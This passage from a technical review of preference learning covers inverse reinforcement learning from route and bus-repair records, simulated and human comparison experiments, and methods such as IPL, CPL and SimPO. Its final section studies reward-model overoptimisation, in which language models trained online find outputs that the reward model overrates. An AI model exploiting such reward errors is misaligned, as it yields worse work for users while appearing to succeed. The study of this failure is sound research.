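| Separate number for each road segment | 49.3 |
| Neural network and separate numbers | 50.3 |

Rewards based on general features, such as distance and road surface, account for about half of the gain. The rest required a separate reward for each road segment, which can reflect that people use a road without showing why. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. The model learned a large bonus for that segment, which cancelled the mistaken penalty and improved the route. This bonus corrects a map error and is not evidence that drivers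 prefer roads with gates.

A model can therefore match people's routes without having found their preferences. The trips came from people using the app's navigation. Some may have followed its suggestion without considering any other route, and others may have taken a familiar road out of habit. The researchers tested the model on the same kind of trips from different dates, so predicting a habit or an accepted suggestion counts as a success. They acknowledge that the model will learn some rewards that don't reflect what travellers want.

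Some preferences couldn't be inferred from route choices even if every traveller planned perfectly. Suppose a driver dislikes each metre of climb as much as they like each metre of descent. All routes between two places have the same net climb, so this preference never affects the choice of route. It is a case of potential shaping, with altitude as the potential, and adding more destinations doesn't reveal it.

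### Two reasons for inferring a reward

Whether these gaps matter depends on what the analyst wants the reward for. Rawat and Rust explain that economists mainly want to predict how people would respond to an untried policy and whether it would make them better off. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars heavily, with little variation from which to learn the effects of a lower tax. A 2022 study estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and simulated alternatives. It found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel could benefit most Danes, raise more revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

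Machine-learning researchers more often want a program that behaves well without anyone having to write down its goal. For a route planner on an unchanged road network, a reward that combines taste, habit and map errors may be good enough. It would be a poor guide to the effects of a new toll or road, because the analyst couldn't tell which parts would stay the same after the change.

Economists can sometimes test predictions of this kind. Rawat and Rust cite a 2006 study by Todd and Wolpin in which a model estimated only on the control group of a field experiment accurately predicted how the treated group's behaviour would change. Passing such a test is much stronger evidence for a model than a good fit to past choices, because a reward that merely describes old behaviour can fail to predict behaviour under new conditions.

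### Observed choices and asked comparisons

Recorded decisions have real consequences for the people who make them. Rust pointed out that subjects in laboratory tests often lack incentives and time to learn, whereas Zurcher had more than 20 years' experience and a job to keep. Records can also cover far more situations than researchers could ask about. The delivery-van experiment produced 1,812 usable answers on one small map, while the Google Maps trips came from all over the world.

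But a large record can contain little information about the choices that matter most. Most of what Rust could learn about when an engine is worth replacing came from Zurcher's 60 replacements. An experimenter could have asked Zurcher about any mileage. Rust also had to decide which options Zurcher was choosing among. He assumed that replacement was possible every month and treated a full workshop as a random shock. He left out the option of moving a bus to a quieter route, although the company did this with its older buses.

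Beliefs cause a similar difficulty. Rust assumed that Zurcher correctly predicted how far each bus would travel. Economists call this assumption rational expectations, and Rawat and Rust note that methods without an explicit model of the transitions still rely on it. If Zurcher overestimated the risk of breakdowns, his choices would look like those of someone with accurate beliefs and a greater dislike of breakdowns. Separating beliefs from preferences requires knowing one of them. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis in which the researchers could assume that servers wanted to win the game. This let them infer the servers' beliefs about where to serve, and they attributed poor choices to distorted beliefs.

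Asking the decision-maker questions can also fill gaps in a record. Few of Rust's buses went beyond 300,000 miles on one engine, and cost functions that fitted the data about equally well gave very different replacement probabilities there, with one rising sharply and another falling. Rust showed Zurcher the curves and asked which looked most like his own practice. He chose the ones that level off at 7 or 8 per cent a month after 350,000 miles, and said that monthly maintenance costs rise only very slowly with mileage. Rust's explanation for the levelling off is that by then the workshop has already replaced many of the engine's parts as they failed.

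## Training experiments with simulated and collected comparisons

Nobody could check Rust's estimates against Zurcher's true costs; Zurcher could only say which curve looked right to him. Training experiments allow such a check because researchers write the reward function themselves. They hide it from the learner, which receives only comparisons made by a simulated chooser or by people who have learned the rewards. The learner fits a reward or a policy to these comparisons, and the researchers use the hidden reward to measure how well the learner behaves.

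### A hundred delivery maps

Knox and colleagues generated 100 maps of their delivery-van game, with different sizes, layouts and rewards. On each map they drew pairs of three-step segments with random starting cells and moves. One simulated chooser compared the segments in each pair by partial return, and another compared them by regret. For each chooser, a learner that assumed the same measure fitted a reward to the chooser's answers.

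The table shows the number of maps on which each learner's policy was near-optimal, meaning it scored above 0.9 on a scale where random driving scores 0 and the best policy scores 1.

| Comparisons | Regret | Partial return |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 | 41 |
| 10 | 66 | 52 |
| 30 | 83 | 73 |
| 100 | 90 | 80 |
| 300 | 97 | 86 |
| 1,000 | 95 | 90 |
| 3,000 | 96 | 91 |

The regret learner did better at every size. Both learners succeeded on many maps after only three comparisons, so the tasks are easy. The reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, such as coins and road surface.

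The regret learner was also at a disadvantage because it only estimated regret. Calculating regret exactly requires finding the best policy for every candidate reward, which is slow, so the learner estimated values from a set of ready-made policies. The researchers removed from this set any policy that was optimal for the true reward.

Longer segments helped the partial-return learner. In a test on 30 maps with noiseless answers, it did about as well as the regret learner with 20-step segments, and sometimes slightly better. A long segment contains more of the consequences of its early moves, so it matters less that partial return ignores what happens after the segment ends.

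Random outcomes hurt the partial-return learner most. In another test, each map had a safe exit with a reward of 50 and one or more risky exits that gave one of two rewards with equal probability. The regret learner succeeded on all ten maps in each of four settings. The partial-return learner failed on all ten when a risky exit gave either 1,000 or −50, although that exit's average reward is 475. Noisy answers didn't help, because the gaps between outcomes were so large that the simulated chooser almost never made a mistake. When the risky exit gave either 100 or −1,000, the partial-return learner failed on all ten maps with noiseless answers but succeeded on all ten with noisy ones.

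### Learners tested on their own assumptions

Each learner in these tests assumed the same kind of score that had produced the simulated answers it learned from. Such a test shows how much a learner could infer from a given number of answers if people chose that way, but not whether they do. Even a learner with an absurd model of choice could pass if the simulated chooser followed the same model and gave informative answers.

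Knox and colleagues therefore also trained each model on answers generated by the other. Each model did best on its own answers. The partial-return learner did better on regret answers than the regret learner did on partial-return answers, so the regret learner may be more sensitive to a wrong assumption. The researchers don't find this worrying, because people don't seem to compare partial returns. That argument depends on their human data, since no simulation could support it.

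### Policies from people's answers

The researchers also tested both models on the 1,812 human answers from the delivery game. They split the answers at random into sets of equal size, fitted both models to each set, and scored the resulting policies by the rewards they had taught the subjects. With about 180 or more answers per set, both models always produced near-optimal driving, and the regret model usually scored slightly higher. With about 90 or fewer, the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often. The difference in scores was significant for sets of 90 and 36 answers but not for sets of 18 (p = 0.076).

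The researchers then tested the learned rewards on 100 other maps where coins, sheep and roads had the same values as before. The two models did about equally well for some sizes of answer set. With about 90 or 360 answers, the partial-return model failed to reach near-optimal driving about twice as often as the other model.

These results overstate how well the partial-return model performs, because the researchers had collected a second round of answers solely to help it. With the 1,437 answers from the first round, the regret model scored 0.999 and the partial-return model scored −12.7, which is far worse than random driving. The first round had no pairs in which one segment ended earlier than the other, so the fit couldn't fix the constant that partial return leaves undetermined. When the researchers removed only the pairs with early endings from the full dataset, the partial-return model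 again scored −12.7. With simulated answers, the partial-return learner also did worse without early endings, while the regret learner was unaffected.

In this game, simulated and human answers therefore lead to the same conclusions about which model needs less data and about the importance of early endings. The human results also show, as the simulations couldn't, that a choice model that predicts answers better doesn't always lead to a better policy. The model with three free weights had predicted people's answers best, but the regret model's policies were at least as good at every dataset size.

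### Advantages used as rewards

In their later paper on mistaking an advantage for a reward, Knox and colleagues simulated preferences based on regret and fitted them as if they were based on partial return. The fitted numbers approximate advantages. The researchers compared choosing the action with the highest number in each state with treating the numbers as rewards and planning ahead.

The experiments compared the two methods 1,080 times across 90 small grid tasks, with different amounts of data, segment lengths and noise. Performance differed in only 75 comparisons. In 73 of these, the better method was the one predicted from the highest total an agent can earn by going round in a loop. The sign of that total decides whether the planner ever finishes, as described earlier. In the other two, both methods were near-optimal.

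The difference disappeared when the researchers shifted the numbers so that the best action's number was exactly 0 in every state, as its true advantage would be. They don't recommend this in practice, because it could change the best policy if people had actually compared partial returns. The other remedy, adding zero-reward steps after the end of an episode, is safer. In 30 tasks, it moved the highest number in each state closer to 0 at every dataset size, though not all the way.

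The researchers fitted advantages to 100,000 noiseless comparisons per task. Q-learning, a standard method that improves its action values by trial and error, learned faster from these advantages than from the true rewards, and faster still from the exact advantages.

All of these answers came from simulated choosers who compared regret and knew the optimal policy. The experiment therefore doesn't cover the more harmful case described earlier, in which people compare bootstrapped returns and the agent stays forever in a state that was only a means to an end.

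### Two simulated people with different beliefs

Marklund and Van Roy simulated two choosers of that kind, one of them with a mistaken belief. Both want a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid and stay there. The first knows that the walls are solid. The second believes that the robot can walk through a wall and come out on the opposite side, and so values all the corners highly. Both choose by comparing bootstrapped returns, with Bradley-Terry noise in their choices.

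The two people gave different answers, but a learner that assumed bootstrapped returns recovered the same reward from both. It did so even though the researchers had made the task harder by leaving out all segments that finished in the same cell.

The need for roughly 15,000 comparisons is a concern, because the delivery-van study collected only about an eighth as many. A reward built from shared features would need fewer, but this learner had to estimate a separate reward and value for each of the 25 cells. The experiment also used the learner's own choice model to generate the answers, so it confirms that goals and beliefs can be separated when people compare bootstrapped returns, but does not show how often people choose this way.

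### Training without a reward model

Fitting a reward and then training on it takes two stages, and errors in the first carry over into the second. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, fit action values directly to the comparisons. They rearrange the Bellman equation to get the reward that any given Q implies,

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s′)],

and put this into the partial-return model. The method alternates between making the implied rewards fit the answers and improving the policy. It also penalises large implied rewards, because otherwise a constant could keep growing without changing the fit. When the researchers removed the penalty, the score on one dataset of a simulated hopping robot fell from 74 to 10.

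The method was tested on eight datasets of simulated robot behaviour, with human answers to comparisons collected for an earlier method, Preference Transformer. The learner learned only from recorded behaviour and could not try out actions of its own. The table shows normalised scores averaged over the eight datasets.

| Source of the reward | Average score | Average spread between runs |
|---|---|---|
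| True reward | 81.5 | 11.0 |
| Simple reward model, as first published | 67.6 | 10.2 |
| Simple reward model, retuned | 83.7 | 8.2 |
| Preference Transformer | 79.2 | 9.1 |
| Inverse preference learning | 79.2 | 4.8 |

Inverse preference learning matched Preference Transformer's average with less than a tenth of the parameters, and its results varied least between runs. It didn't beat a well-tuned reward model. Retuning the reward model and training it on shorter pieces of the segments raised its average by 16 points, far more than the gap between it and inverse preference learning. A published lead of a few points over a reward model may reflect how carefully the researchers tuned the baseline.

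On five robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark, a script answered the comparisons. As the number of comparisons rose from 500 to 4,000, the average success rate rose from 41 to 63 per cent for inverse preference learning and from 44 to 60 per cent for the reward model. Hejna and Sadigh reported each method's best point during training. Someone who doesn't know the true reward couldn't identify that point, so these figures are somewhat optimistic for both methods.

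Hejna and colleagues ran a similar test of contrastive preference learning, which fits a policy directly to comparisons based on regret. They used six MetaWorld tasks and recorded behaviour that succeeded about half the time. To generate the comparisons, they estimated the regret of each 64-step segment from the values and policy of an expert agent that always succeeded. Their main baseline fitted a reward model and then trained a policy on it. With one comparison for every two segments, contrastive preference learning beat earlier methods on five of the six tasks. When the robot saw images instead of exact positions, it performed about as well as the baseline. Training from images took 10.2 hours and 2.1 million parameters with contrastive preference learning, compared with 16.5 hours and 9.6 million parameters with the baseline.

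The advantage over the baseline was larger when the researchers labelled every possible pair of segments, which takes 3.1 million answers for 2,500 segments. A person who ranked the segments instead would still need about 25,000 comparisons, even without making a mistake, so such a dataset is realistic only with a simulated chooser.

Hejna and colleagues also used four of the human datasets from the table above, with 100 or 500 answers each. The next table shows their results alongside those for inverse preference learning. Each paper reports results from its own run of a reward model.

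| Dataset | Reward model, first paper | Inverse preference learning | Reward model, second paper | Contrastive preference learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, replay | 70.2 | 73.6 | 60.2 | 72.4 |
| Hopper, expert | 103.0 | 74.5 | 88.6 | 109.1 |
| Walker, replay | 68.8 | 59.9 | 71.6 | 48.3 |
| Walker, expert | 109.1 | 108.5 | 99.9 | 109.2 |

The human results differ from the simulated ones. Contrastive preference learning scored 20 points above its baseline on one dataset and 23 below it on another. The two papers' reward models also differ by up to 14 points on the same data, so small leads in either paper are weak evidence that one method is better.

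The researchers suspect that the answers for the Walker replay data don't follow the regret model, because one person gave them all by following preset rules. If so, the dataset reflects those rules more than ordinary human judgment. For contrastive preference learning, the researchers first used the human answers to train a classifier to predict which of two whole segments the person would prefer, then used the classifier to label many more pairs. Most of the comparisons used to train the final policy therefore came from the classifier.

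### Making comparisons out of rewards

Khorasani and colleagues do the reverse and turn numerical rewards into comparisons. Their learner stores past states and actions and keeps a running estimate of Q. For a stored state, it compares the action it took there with the action it took in the most similar other stored state. It treats the action with the higher estimated Q as preferred and uses the result to train the policy with the two-option loss described earlier.

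They compared this with soft actor-critic, a standard method that maximises reward plus an entropy bonus, on six control tasks with simulated bodies and vehicles. Each method had ten million interactions with the environment and five runs. The new method matched or exceeded soft actor-critic and improved more smoothly. On one task, driving a car up a hill, they found no settings with which soft actor-critic learned at all.

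The researchers conclude that dropping numerical rewards does not reduce performance once the comparisons agree with the optimal Q. But in this experiment the learner used rewards to estimate Q, and that estimate determined every comparison. The result shows that comparisons can convey information already learned from rewards. Human annotators would have to supply that information themselves.

A second experiment withheld the rewards from the learner. An agent moved for 20 steps on a grid where 40 per cent of its moves went in the opposite direction, and simulated annotators compared whole trajectories by their total reward. The new method learned faster than two baselines that fitted a reward model and then applied reinforcement learning, one with twice as much data as the other. It nearly matched an agent that could see the true rewards.

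Each answer was the majority vote of 500 annotators, who each followed the Bradley-Terry formula. If two trajectories differ by 0.2 in total reward, a single annotator picks the better one 55 per cent of the time, but the majority picks it about 99 per cent of the time. The vote removes most of the noise and most of the information about how large the differences are. The researchers report the same pattern with smaller panels.

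The results also depended on α, the number that converts the policy's log-probabilities into predicted answers. The best value was 0.001. At 1 the agent hardly learned, and at 10⁻⁸ it did worse than at 0.001. According to the theorem for single actions, a smaller α should make the final policy less random, and at 0.001 it should be almost deterministic unless the annotators are very inconsistent. The result at 10⁻⁸ was probably poor because the predicted answers barely depend on the policy when α is that small, so training has almost nothing to adjust.

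### Dropping the reference model

In work on language models, people's comparisons are common but the true reward is unknown, so researchers have to judge the outcome in some other way. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, study what happens when developers drop the reference model that DPO and most reinforcement learning on reward models rely on. They start from simple preference optimisation (SimPO), a 2024 variant of DPO that does without one. If |y| is the number of tokens in a response, SimPO scores the response as

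(β/|y|) log π(y|x)

and adjusts the policy to increase

σ(score of chosen − score of rejected − m),

where m is a fixed margin.

Most of this follows from the DPO derivation, with an entropy bonus of weight α replacing the reference penalty. The probability of preferring one response to another is then the sigmoid of α times the difference in their log-probabilities.

The derivation doesn't produce the division by length or the margin, and Çağatan and Akgün describe both as practical additions. Dividing by length counters the bias towards short responses that comes from using raw log-probabilities. With the margin, the formula no longer gives choice probabilities. If two responses have equal scores and m is 1, it gives 0.27 for each response beating the other, and these don't add up to one.

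SimPO works well on a fixed dataset of comparisons. Çağatan and Akgün tested whether an entropy bonus also works in online training, where the model writes new responses and a reward model scores them. They trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and used GPT-4o-mini to compare the models' summaries with reference summaries. The main danger in online training is overoptimisation, in which the reward model's scores keep rising while the summaries get worse.

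At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, all three models soon overoptimised, whatever the weight on entropy, although training with a reference penalty works well at that rate. At 10⁻⁷, the smallest and largest models trained stably. The smallest also improved on its starting point, but it did about as well without an entropy bonus, so the improvement came from the low learning rate. The 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimised even at 5 × 10⁻⁸ and never improved on its starting point. Entropy tended to fall in the stable runs and rise in the overoptimised ones.

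The formulas suggest why an entropy bonus protects so little. For responses of a given length, it is equivalent to a penalty for moving away from a reference model that assigns every string of tokens the same probability. Suppose the reward model mistakenly scores a garbled summary 2 points above a good one, and the weight on the bonus or penalty is 1. With an entropy bonus, the best policy produces the garbled summary 7.4 times as often as the good one. If the penalty instead uses a reference model that gives the garbled summary a millionth of the good one's probability, the best policy produces the garbled summary about once for every 135,000 good ones.

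Çağatan and Akgün ran each configuration only once, so chance may explain why the middle-sized model did worse than both the smaller and the larger one. They also tried a second dataset but abandoned it because they couldn't get DPO to beat the starting model on it. They attribute SimPO's success on fixed data to the dataset and the margin taking over part of the reference model's role. SimPO learns only from responses already in the dataset, whereas a model trained online can find new responses that the reward model overrates and earn a high score each time it repeats them.
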